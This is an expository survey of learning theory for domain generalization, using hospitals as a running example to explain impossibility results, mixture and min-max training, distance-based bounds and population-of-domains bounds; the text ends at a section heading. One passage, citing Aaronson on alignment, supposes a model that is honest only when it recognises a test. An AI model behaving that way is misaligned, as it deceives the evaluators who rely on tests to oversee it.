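# Provable generalization from several source domains to unseen target domains

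## The problem, and what would make a condition checkable

Domain generalization means training a model on data from several domains (places, periods or populations) so that it also works in a domain that supplied no data. Ordinary learning theory does not cover this task because it assumes that the model will be used on examples from the same distribution as its training data. That assumption fails when a model is used at a new hospital. Theorists have worked on the problem since at least 2011, and every guarantee of low error they have proved depends on some condition that relates the new domain to the training domains.

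Suppose a team trains a classifier on records from three hospitals to predict, from a patient's lab results and vital signs, whether the patient has a certain disease. On new patients, it is wrong 5% of the time at the first hospital, 8% at the second and 12% at the third. A fourth hospital, which contributed no records, wants to use it. The classifier's error rate there can't be inferred from these three measurements, either by averaging them (about 8.3%) or by cautiously taking the highest (12%).

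Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, ran a real experiment much like this one, with 44,837 intensive-care patients from three Dutch hospitals. They pooled the records of two teaching hospitals, one of which does no heart surgery, and trained a model to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. They then tested it at a third, academic hospital. At the two source hospitals the pooled model did as well as each hospital's own model. At the academic hospital it reached an AUROC of 71.1%, against 76.5% for a model trained there. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 50% is chance.) The pooled model lost less than two points among heart-surgery patients alone, and less than two among all the others.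 Most of the loss therefore seems to come from comparisons between the two groups. The model put the average risk of the academic hospital's heart-surgery patients at 6.8%, while the true rate was 2.2%.

Losses of this size are common. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that intensive-care mortality models lost roughly 6 to 11.5 points of AUROC when moved between two hospital datasets. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review, found that performance typically fell by nearly 5 to 10 points on outside patients, and that more than two thirds of the studies included no outside test.

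The people with the most to gain from a guarantee are those who cannot train a model of their own. Dam and colleagues note that small hospitals may lack the records to retrain one, and in *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) want to apply what research hospitals learn to rural populations with little data. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, provides another motive. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (December 2025), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that alignment is, from a certain perspective, a problem of generalizing outside the training distribution. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, so the concern is how it behaves afterwards on prompts unlike those in its training. A model that is always honest can give the same test results as one that is honest only when it recognises a test. Aaronson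 would like theorems that do for this problem what PAC learning ("probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from samples) and VC dimension did in the 1980s for generalization within one distribution. The same gap motivates part of *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because infinitely many functions fit any training set and differ elsewhere.

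### Domains, error and training

A *domain* is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, here the measurements and diagnoses of one hospital's patients. The three hospitals that supply labelled records are the *source domains* D1, D2 and D3, and the fourth is the *target domain* T. The *error*, or risk, of a classifier h on a domain D is the probability of a wrong prediction there:

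err(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for a random patient (x, y) from D.

For predictions other than yes or no, the expected value of some loss takes its place.

The learner picks h from a *hypothesis class*, the set of predictors it can choose from. The usual measure of a class's richness is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The rules "ill if the lab value exceeds t" have VC dimension 1. A threshold can label any single patient ill or healthy, but with two patients, no threshold labels the one with the lower value ill and the one with the higher value healthy. Rules that split a plot of two lab values along a straight line have VC dimension 3.

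For a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² labelled patients from one hospital are enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a classifier whose error at that hospital is within ε of the best in the class. Hospitals with enough records can therefore estimate figures like 5%, 8% and 12% as precisely as they like. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) set this estimation problem aside by assuming unlimited data from every source, and ask what can still go wrong.

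The most common way to use several sources is *pooled training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average error on all the source data combined. *Min-max training* chooses the predictor with the lowest error on its worst source domain. The two methods can choose different predictors. Suppose the class also contains a classifier with an error of 10% at each of the three hospitals. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, pooled training keeps the original classifier (8.3% on average against 10%), and min-max training switches to the new one (10% at worst against 12%). If the third hospital supplies only a few patients, its 12% error barely affects the pooled average.

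The learner receives labelled samples from k source domains, but no data from the target domain T, and returns one classifier h. The goal is to prove an upper bound on err(h, T). Many different bounds fit this description because researchers define "performs well" on new domains differently.

### Four meanings of "performs well"

In its oldest sense, generalization to unseen domains means that err(h, D) is small on average over domains D drawn from P. Here P is a *population of domains*, a probability distribution over domains from which the sources and the target both come. For example, P might be all the hospitals in a country, each equally likely. The average equals the error on one large domain that mixes all the others, so much of ordinary learning theory carries over.

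An average can hide a lot. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% can mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors on the remaining quarter. It can equally mean an error of 25% everywhere. A health ministry might accept the second classifier and would certainly withdraw the first. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore ask for low error on all but a small fraction of domains:

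Pr[err(h, D) > τ] ≤ γ, for a random domain D from P.

With τ = 30% and γ = 5%, for instance, the error may exceed 30% at no more than 5% of hospitals. A low average error ensures this only when the average is very low. The fraction of domains with error above τ is at most the average error divided by τ, so if the average is 1%, at most 3.3% of hospitals have error above 30%. If the average is 25%, up to 83% of them could.

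A stricter goal allows no exceptions and requires err(h, D) to stay below τ on every domain in a stated set. This requires a description of the set, but no population of domains. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) argues that training for the worst case tends to give over-cautious predictors that guard against domains nobody is likely to meet. It instead fixes a probability α, say 95%, and looks for the predictor with the lowest error level that holds on a random domain with probability α. At α = 100% this becomes the worst-case goal again, except for domains of probability zero. The objection is strong for someone who runs a classifier at hundreds of hospitals, but weaker for a single rural hospital, which cannot know whether it is among the 5% of exceptions and, being unusual, has some reason to fear that it is.

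The last meaning is "as well as the source evidence allows". In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues require only that, on any target, h do about as well as the worst of the classifiers that perform acceptably on all the sources. So h is guaranteed to do well at the fourth hospital if all those classifiers do, but it may do badly if any of them does.

### Why some restriction is needed

Take any distribution of patients' measurements at the fourth hospital, and imagine two versions of the hospital. In T0 each patient has some diagnosis. T1 has the same patients with every diagnosis reversed. Whatever h predicts for a patient is wrong in exactly one of the two versions, so

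err(h, T0) + err(h, T1) = 1,

and at least one of the two errors is 50% or more. The sources play no part in this calculation. There may be three of them or three thousand, and h may be perfect on all of them. The source records are the same whichever version turns out to be real, so they give the learner no reason to prepare for one and not the other. Unlabelled records from the fourth hospital would not help either, since the two versions have identical inputs. A coin toss has an error of 50% in both, and without a restriction on T no method can promise anything better.

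Probably no real hospital has all its diagnoses reversed, but excluding such hospitals is a restriction on T, and a theorem has to state it. A natural restriction is that one fixed rule from a small hypothesis class gives the correct label everywhere, without noise. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even this is too weak. In their setting there are infinitely many possible inputs, and the learner sees the correct labels on a finite set of them and must recover the rule on all the rest. For any class of at least three classifiers and any training size M, they show that there are M training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the class.

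The proof starts from the fact that, on any input, at least two of three yes-or-no classifiers must agree. Over infinitely many inputs, some pair therefore agrees infinitely often. If the training set consists of M inputs on which that pair agrees, the labels are the same whichever classifier of the pair is the true one, so the learner returns the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

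Yang and colleagues also prove a version that allows some error instead of requiring exact recovery. They construct a training distribution that covers infinitely many inputs, though not all. With this distribution, there is a fixed ε such that, for every learner and every sample size, some rule in the class leaves the learner's target error above ε with probability at least one half. Neither a small class nor a large sample removes the problem. A guarantee needs a stated reason why the inputs with known labels should be informative about the others.

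### What can change between domains

Most restrictions on the target start by specifying what may change and what must stay the same. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label, Pr(y | x), stays the same. For example, the fourth hospital sees older patients, but a given set of measurements indicates the same risk as at the other hospitals. Under *label shift*, the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label, Pr(x | y), stays the same. The standard example is an outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same as before. The remaining possibility is a change in Pr(y | x) that label shift does not explain. For example, a new batch of laboratory chemicals can change the risk that a reading of 7 indicates.

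Data without labels often cannot distinguish these cases. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) construct an example in which the same unlabelled target data fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the two shifts imply different errors. In a simpler example of the same kind, 10% of patients at the source hospital are ill, and a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The classifier "ill if the test is positive" has an error of 10% there. At the source hospital 18% of patients test positive, compared with half at the fourth hospital.

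If the cause is label shift, half the patients at the fourth hospital are ill, the test works as before, and the error is still 10%. If the cause is covariate shift, only half the patients with a positive test are ill, as at the source, and the error is about 25.6%. If the relation between test and disease has changed in some other way, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, full knowledge of the source domain and of the target's inputs determines the target accuracy only if the assumptions allow just one relation Pr(y | x) for the target.

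Garg and colleagues define covariate shift so that all target inputs lie where the source has inputs. Without that overlap, an unchanged relation between input and label guarantees very little about error on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews two theorems that Ben-David and colleagues proved about this case in 2010. Both assume the unchanged relation and add one condition. The first adds that some classifier in the class has low combined error on source and target. The second adds that the two input distributions are close, as measured by how often classifiers in the class disagree with each other on each domain. In both settings, the learner's target error can exceed one half with probability greater than one half.

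A toy example shows both failures. Every patient at the source hospital is an ill adult, and every patient at the target hospital is a healthy child. The same rule, that adults are ill and children are healthy, holds at both hospitals. If the class contains only the classifiers "everyone is ill" and "no one is ill", these two disagree about every patient at both hospitals, so the measured distance between the hospitals is zero. The learner picks "everyone is ill", which is right about every source patient and wrong about every target patient. A richer class that treats adults and children separately contains a classifier that is perfect at both hospitals, but the source data include no children and so don't determine what to predict for them.

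### What data can check

Some condition is unavoidable, so it matters whether anyone can check it. Conditions differ in what data the check requires.

| What can test the condition | Example for the fourth hospital |
|---|---|
| Source data alone | Some classifier in the class has an error of at most 12% at each of the three source hospitals |
| Unlabelled target data | The fourth hospital's patients fall within the range of measurements that the three hospitals cover |
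| Labelled target data only | The same measurements carry the same risk of disease at the fourth hospital |
| No data | No hospital that might ever adopt the classifier differs from the three by more than a stated amount |

Assumptions of the last kind are common in this field. Eastwood and colleagues complain that structural limits on how domains may differ are often hard to justify and impossible to test.

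A standard bound, in the form that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives, contains one term for each of the first three rows. For a source domain S,

err(h, T) ≤ err(h, S) + disc + λ.

The source error can be measured on source data. The discrepancy, disc, is how much more often h disagrees with a classifier f on the target than on the source, for the f in the class that makes this difference largest. It involves no labels, so it can be measured with unlabelled target data. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err(f, S) + err(f, T) for any single f in the class, and it generally can't be estimated without target labels.

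To prove the bound, let f be any member of the class. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either h disagrees with f about that patient or f is wrong too. So err(h, T) is at most the rate at which h and f disagree on the target, plus err(f, T). Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most disc. On the source, h and f can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err(h, S) + err(f, S). Together, these steps show that err(h, T) is at most err(h, S) + disc + err(f, S) + err(f, T), and choosing the f that minimizes the sum of the last two terms makes that sum λ.

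With a source error of 8% and a discrepancy of 3%, the bound is 11% plus λ. If the target is instead the source hospital with every diagnosis reversed, the inputs are identical, so disc is zero and both measurable terms are small. But the errors of any f on the two domains add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

Throughout this subject, a condition loose enough to test on the sources may imply almost nothing about the target. The source records can establish that some classifier does well at all three hospitals, but the argument with T0 and T1 still works when that is true. Vuong and colleagues find the same pattern when they sort conditions into necessary and sufficient ones. A predictor that is optimal on every domain must be optimal on each source, and source data can test that. To make this condition sufficient, they add further requirements.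 One of these, which a handful of sources cannot verify, is that the sources together cover every combination of the features that cause the label and the features that merely accompany it.

Labelled target data would show whether many of the stronger conditions hold, but a hospital with such data has much less need for the theorem. With about 740 randomly chosen patients whose diagnoses are known, it can measure the error of one fixed classifier to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the other hospitals. A guarantee is most useful to a hospital that has not collected those diagnoses or cannot collect them.

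Source data can also refute an assumption. If the same measurements mean a 30% risk of disease at one source hospital and 60% at another, then the relation between measurements and disease is not the same everywhere, and theorems that assume it is do not apply. Agreement among the three hospitals is reasonable but weaker evidence that the relation is the same at a fourth, and putting a number on that support requires a further assumption about how the fourth hospital came to be the target.

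## Targets that are mixtures of the sources or close to them

The simplest useful restriction is that the target is a *mixture* of the sources. To draw a patient from a mixture, pick one of the source hospitals at random, with fixed probabilities, and then draw a random patient from that hospital. Suppose the fourth hospital's patients are in effect 20% draws from the first hospital, 30% from the second and 50% from the third. The classifier with errors of 5%, 8% and 12% at the sources then has an error at the fourth hospital of

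0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 9.4%.

The same holds for any weights w1, …, wk that are not negative and sum to 1:

err(h, w1D1 + … + wkDk) = w1 err(h, D1) + … + wk err(h, Dk).

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the error is at most 12% whatever the weights are, and the learner doesn't need to know them. This guarantee holds for any hypothesis class, however the sources differ from one another. It applies to error rates and other averages over patients, but not to AUROC, which is computed by comparing pairs of patients.

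The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources. If 10%, 15% and 25% of the patients at the three sources are over 80, then every mixture has between 10% and 25% of such patients, so a hospital with 40% is not a mixture. The share of any other group, including patients with a particular diagnosis, must also lie between its lowest and highest shares at the sources. A mixture of three sources has only two free weights, but real hospitals differ in hundreds of ways, so a separately run hospital will almost never be an exact mixture. We can sometimes refute the assumption from unlabelled records, as we did with the patients over 80, but we can't confirm it from them, because reversing every diagnosis at a hospital would leave those records unchanged.

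The target is more plausibly a mixture of the sources when the domains are parts of one larger population. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train one model without handing over their data. A client such as a phone may take part only when it is charging or online, so the training data may weight users quite differently from later use. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) therefore let the target be any mixture of the clients' distributions. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still makes this assumption, defining its target as a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights.

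### Min-max training

For any classifier, the worst mixture is a single source with weight 1. A learner who wants the lowest guaranteed error over all mixtures should therefore minimize the highest source error, which is min-max training. Pooled training can do much worse by this standard. Dwork and colleagues, in their work on how many domains suffice, give an example with two predictors, one with an error of 30% on every domain and another with no errors on half of the domains and an error of 50% on the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is 25%, even though it does no better than random guessing on half of the domains. Min-max training picks the first because its highest error is 30% rather than 50%.

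More data would not change this choice, since pooled training has already found the lowest average. Mohri and colleagues prove a similar point for predictors that output probabilities. Suppose that, among patients with certain measurements, all are ill at hospital A and half are ill at hospital B. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true diagnosis. With equal numbers of these patients from each hospital, pooled training predicts a 75% risk of illness, and its loss is about 0.29 at A and 0.84 at B. Min-max training predicts 50%, with a loss of 0.69 at both. This lowers the worst-case loss by about 0.14 but raises the loss at A by about 0.40. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the target is to resemble B.

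Min-max training also depends heavily on the smallest source. In Mohri and colleagues' bound, the sampling error for a mixture grows with the square root of w1²/n1 + … + wk²/nk, where wi is the weight of source i in the mixture and ni is the number of patients from that source. Suppose the three hospitals supply 4,500, 4,500 and 1,000 patients. The estimate is about as precise as one from 10,000 patients when the target mixes the hospitals in those proportions, but only as precise as one from 1,000 when the target is just like the third hospital.

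A large neural network with low error on the worst source's training data may also do poorly on new data from that source. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran min-max training over groups within a dataset, a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). One dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained on the pooled data correctly classified 97.3% of test images overall but only 60.0% in its worst group.

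With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but barely changed it on two other datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, it stayed at 41.1%. The networks had fitted nearly all their training data, so every group's training error was close to zero and the min-max objective had nothing left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training before the networks could fit everything, group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the same comparison, pooled training reached at most 60.0%, 41.1% and 66.0% respectively. Every test group also appeared in training, so these large gains concern mixtures of known groups, not new domains such as an unseen hospital.

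### Negative weights

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go beyond mixtures by letting some weights be negative. The weights still sum to 1, but each may be as low as some limit −a. The idea is that the differences among the sources show in which directions hospitals vary, and that a new hospital may lie further out in the same directions. The highest error over all such combinations of k sources is

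(1 + ka) × (highest source error) − a × (sum of the source errors).

With three hospitals and a = 0.5, this is 2.5 × 12% − 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%. The worst combination gives the third hospital a weight of 2 and each of the others −0.5. For a classifier with 10% error at all three hospitals, the formula gives 10% for every a. Extrapolation therefore favors equal errors, even when equalizing them raises the error at the best hospital.

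A combination with negative weights may not describe a possible hospital. If 10% of patients at the first two hospitals are on dialysis and 2% at the third, the weights −0.5, −0.5 and 2 give a dialysis share of −6%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations can contain negative probabilities. The 17.5% bound holds for every real hospital that is such a combination, but there may be few of them, and it is hard to picture which hospitals a given value of a covers.

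Their main example, Colored MNIST, does fit the form exactly. It consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour indicates the right class 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. The domains are otherwise generated in the same way, so the test domain equals eight times the first training domain minus seven times the second. A classifier that relies only on colour has errors of 20% and 10% in the training domains, so its error in the test domain is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

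A classifier that relies on shape has an error of at least 25% in every domain, because the labels contain that much noise. Pooled training and min-max training both select colour, since even its worse source error, 20%, is below 25%. If weights can be as low as −a, the worst case for colour becomes 20% + 10% × a, so shape is selected once a exceeds 0.5. In the experiments, pooled training classified 17.1% of test images correctly, min-max training 22.3%, and the two versions of risk extrapolation 66.1% and 68.7%. However, Krueger and colleagues mark some of their results as tuned on the test domain. When they tuned on source data only in DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods, risk extrapolation and pooled training were nearly level on Colored MNIST (52.1% and 52.0%). Equal errors are also a poor aim when one hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, because the method may then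 make predictions worse at other hospitals for no benefit.

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) points out that the worst-case problem doesn't show how much harder it is to prepare for extrapolation than for mixtures, because in both cases the learner only has to guard against a finite list of combinations. The paper instead studies a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, an adversary picks a combination of the sources, and the learner incurs the resulting loss. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. Each source's loss is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), so it is easy to minimize on its own.

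For mixtures, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee after t rounds grows like log t, and pooled training on all the domains seen so far achieves it. If weights can be negative, the adversary can subtract one bowl-shaped loss from another and produce a loss with many separate low points. If the adversary can also respond to the learner's choices, no learner can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, regret grows at least like √t. A noisy form of pooled training can match that rate, but only if it can call a solver for hard optimization problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that making the average regret vanish is NP-hard in this case, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP.

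Pooled training does well here despite the toy case because regret sums losses over many targets, so a predictor can do badly in some rounds and still have a low average loss. A single hospital that adopts the classifier once doesn't benefit from this averaging. The hardness results also consider combinations of losses without requiring each combination to correspond to a valid distribution, so they may overstate the difficulty for real targets.

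### Distances between inputs

Exact combinations are rare, so most theory asks only that the target be close to the sources. The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in the class,

err(h, T) ≤ err(h, S) + d(S, T) + λ.

This bound has the same form as the one in the previous section, and the same proof works, but it uses a different distance. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The distance d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. Because d doesn't depend on h, one measurement covers every classifier the learner might choose, but d is larger than the previous distance.

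To estimate d, one can mix equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and look for the rule of the form "f and g disagree about this patient" that best predicts which hospital each patient came from. If that rule is wrong for 40% of patients, d is 1 − 2 × 40% = 20%. With a source error of 8%, the bound is 28% plus λ, the lowest combined error of a single classifier on both hospitals. A rich class may contain a pair of classifiers that disagree exactly when a record has one hospital's formatting. Then d is 1 and the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A small class keeps d down but may contain no classifier that works at both hospitals, which makes λ large.

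The bound needs both terms because, by the two impossibility theorems from 2010, neither a small d nor a small λ is enough alone. In the earlier example of ill adults and healthy children, d is 0 but λ is 1 when the class has only the classifiers "everyone is ill" and "no one is ill". When the class can treat adults and children separately, λ is 0 but d is 1, because two classifiers can disagree only about children.

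Many popular methods try to reduce d by training an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of features, until the features from different hospitals look alike. This can increase λ. Suppose 10% of patients at the source are ill and 50% at the target, and the features have identical distributions at both. Any classifier that uses only these features predicts illness equally often at the two hospitals. If it predicts illness for 10% of patients, it must be wrong about at least 40% of those at the target. For any other share, its error rates at the two hospitals still add up to at least 40%, so λ is at least 40% while d is zero. Krueger and colleagues give the same reason for distrusting feature-matching methods in cases where the share of each label changes.

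Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, extend the bound to several sources. They consider the *convex hull* of the sources, which is the set of all their mixtures, and find the mixture closest to the target. Their bound on the target error has four terms:

- the weighted average of the source errors, with that mixture's weights
- γ, the distance from the target's inputs to the mixture's inputs
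- ε, the largest distance between any two sources
- the average difference between the target's labelling rule and the mixture's

The source data determine ε and the error on each source, so Albuquerque and colleagues train an encoder to reduce both. But an encoder that makes three hospitals indistinguishable may leave a fourth as easy to recognise as before, and the bound gives no control over that. ε is also unnecessary in the simplest case, where the target is an exact mixture and one labelling rule holds everywhere. Their bound for the fourth hospital is then 9.4% + ε, while the calculation at the start of this section gives exactly 9.4%. Reducing ε may still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it lowers the error on a mixture.

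### Distances that include the labels

A bound doesn't need λ if it uses distances between joint distributions of inputs and labels. For example, suppose 97% of a hospital's patients come from a mixture of the sources and the other 3% could come from any distribution. If the model's error on the mixture is at most 12%, its error at the hospital is at most 0.97 × 12% + 3%, or about 14.6%. Mohri and colleagues prove a general version, which takes the error bound for mixtures and adds the distance between the target and the nearest mixture, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

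A distance like that counts every difference between domains, including those that don't matter for prediction. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares domains only by how classifiers perform on them. A classifier's *excess error* on a domain is its error minus the lowest error any classifier in the class achieves there. The *transfer measure* is the largest increase in excess error from source to target among classifiers in a chosen set. By definition, the target error of a classifier in the set is at most its source error, plus the transfer measure, plus the lowest target error minus the lowest source error.

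Their example shows the benefit of this. Patients are ill if a lab value, which ranges from −1 to 1, is below 0, and healthy otherwise. At the source hospital 10% of patients are ill, and at the target hospital 90% are. The two distributions are very far apart, but the threshold 0 makes no errors on either. For thresholds within 0.01 of it, the error changes by at most 0.8 percentage points between the hospitals. But this set of thresholds is narrow. If we know only that a learner's source error is at most 1%, its threshold might be −0.1, which misses a tenth of the ill patients and has an error of 1% at the source and 9% at the target.

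Computing the transfer measure requires labelled target data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used held-out domains for this and found that many existing methods fail the test. The classifier a method finds often has others close to it that keep high source accuracy but lose much of their target accuracy.

Another approach is to fix a distance in advance and certify the error of one finished model for every target within it. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a model's source error is p, then on any target within distance ρ its error is at most

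p + 2√(r(1 − r)p(1 − p)) + r(1 − 2p), with r = 1 − (1 − ρ²)²,

as long as ρ is not too large. For a source error of 8%, the certificate is 12.2% at a distance of 0.05, 17.2% at 0.1 and 29.2% at 0.2. For scale, if two hospitals differ only in that 10% of patients are ill at one and 20% at the other, their distance is about 0.1.

The certificate is computed from only the model's losses on a sample of source data, with a small correction for sample size. It doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to full-size image and language networks, for which earlier certificates took too much computation or were too loose. The radius has to be assumed, because a source sample can't show how far away the fourth hospital is. The certificate therefore guarantees an error of at most 17.2% only if the distance is at most 0.1. That can still be useful to someone who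 knows roughly how much hospitals tend to differ.

Recent bounds have the same gap. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proves that the target error is at most the weighted source error plus L × W. L limits how fast the loss can change over distance. W is the Wasserstein distance between the target and a mixture of the sources, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The training data doesn't determine W for an unseen hospital.

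Yeom and colleagues bound a similar distance, for a held-out source, by the sum of a training loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter R of the feature space. But two distributions in a space of diameter R are never more than R apart, so the bound would hold even without the other two terms. It therefore doesn't prove that reducing the training loss brings the domains closer.

The terms in all these bounds become measurable at different times:

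| When | What one can measure |
|---|---|
| During training, from source data | Error on each source, and the distances between sources |
| Once the new hospital supplies records without diagnoses | The distance from its inputs to a source (d) or to the nearest mixture (γ) |
| Once it supplies diagnoses too | λ, differences between labelling rules, the transfer measure, and distances that include labels |

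For a target that has supplied no data, only the first row is available, and the rest of the bound is an assumption.

### Experiments inside and outside the hull

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, tested whether more training data helps on targets at various distances from the sources. In one experiment they trained networks to tell birds from cats in upright photographs and photographs rotated by 60°, then tested them on rotations between 30° and 150°. As the training set grew, the test error fell steadily for small rotations but not for large ones, where it stayed relatively high even with the largest training sets. Similarly, for networks trained on sharp and slightly blurred images, more training data improved performance on mild blur but not reliably on heavy blur.

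Results on other datasets varied more. With handwritten digits at 0° and 30°, more data lowered the error at every test angle up to 60°, but at larger angles the error fell less and levelled off at a higher value. Networks trained on one well-known collection of small photographs kept improving on photographs from another, probably because the two collections are similar. Tuning the training settings on source data did not change the pattern for rotated photographs. Pre-training on other images lowered the error at first, but at 135° the error still rose as the training set grew.

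Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain these results with a version of the convex-hull bound, which gives a guarantee for targets inside the hull and a weaker one for targets outside it the farther they are from the hull. The experiments support the general idea that nearby targets are easier, but they don't test the theorem's condition. Although 30° lies between 0° and 60°, a mixture of upright images and images at 60° contains no images at 30°, so the mixture guarantee doesn't explain the networks' success at that angle. Their success depends on how they treat angles they have never seen, which a bound on mixtures doesn't cover.

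## Targets drawn from the same population as the sources

A distance bound helps only if we know how far the new hospital is from the source hospitals. Another approach assumes instead that the k source hospitals and the new one are independent random draws from the same population of hospitals P. The new hospital then relates to the source hospitals as a new patient relates to the patients in an ordinary training set.

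### A finite example

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate classifiers, fixed in advance, and enough records from each source hospital to determine every candidate's error there exactly. A candidate passes at a hospital if its error there is at most 30%. The learner looks for a candidate that passes at every source hospital.

A candidate that fails at more than 10% of the hospitals in the population passes at a random hospital with probability below 0.9, so it passes at all k sources with probability below 0.9^k. There are at most 1,000 such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes at all k sources is below 1,000 × 0.9^k, which drops under 5% at k = 94. With about 100 source hospitals, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every candidate that passes at all of them fails at no more than 10% of new hospitals.

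Having a million candidates would raise the number of hospitals needed to only 160, whereas reducing failures to 1% of new hospitals would raise it to 986. With the three hospitals of the running example, the same calculation guarantees only that a candidate that passes at all three fails at no more than about 96% of new ones. Extra patients can't improve any of these numbers, because the example already assumes that the source errors are known exactly.

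### Average error over new domains

Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott studied the problem in 2011 with an example from blood tests. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) describes the same example. A machine called a flow cytometer measures cells from a patient's blood, and an expert labels each cell by type, for example as a lymphocyte (a kind of white blood cell) or not. Labelling by hand is slow, so the aim is a classifier that works on new patients. Each patient is a domain and each cell is an example. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's classifier also receives the new patient's unlabelled cells, so it has some data from the target domain.

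Muandet and colleagues assume that domains come from a distribution over domains, and that the relation between input and label either stays the same across domains or varies smoothly with the input distribution. Their method represents each domain's inputs as one point in a feature space and measures the differences between domains as the average squared distance of these points from their mean. It then looks for a transformation of the inputs that makes this distance small while preserving the information in the inputs about the label. Their analysis shows that reducing these differences improves expected performance on new domains, but it bounds only the average error over those domains.

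In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove a bound of this kind for a much wider range of models. The bound uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random noise. Each item in a sample gets a random sign, plus or minus, and the complexity is how well, on average, the losses of the best-matching predictor line up with the signs. For typical classes, it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of items.

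With k domains and n examples from each, pooled training's average error over the population exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by an amount on the order of

1/√(kn) + 1/√k.

The proof separates two sources of error. The patients in the data may not represent their hospitals, which gives the term 1/√(kn), and the hospitals may not represent the population of hospitals, which gives 1/√k. With 9,000 patients from three hospitals, the terms are about 0.01 and 0.58, ignoring constants. With the same number of patients from 100 hospitals, the first term is unchanged and the second falls to 0.10.

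The bound also has large constants. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is 3√(ln(80)/(2k)), where k is the number of source domains. For three hospitals, this term is about 2.6, which makes the bound useless because no error exceeds 1. Reducing this term alone to 0.1 takes nearly 2,000 hospitals. The bound does allow any difference between domains, including changes in what a given set of measurements means. However, it compares pooled training only with the best predictor in the class, which may itself be poor.

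### Why general methods struggle to beat pooled training

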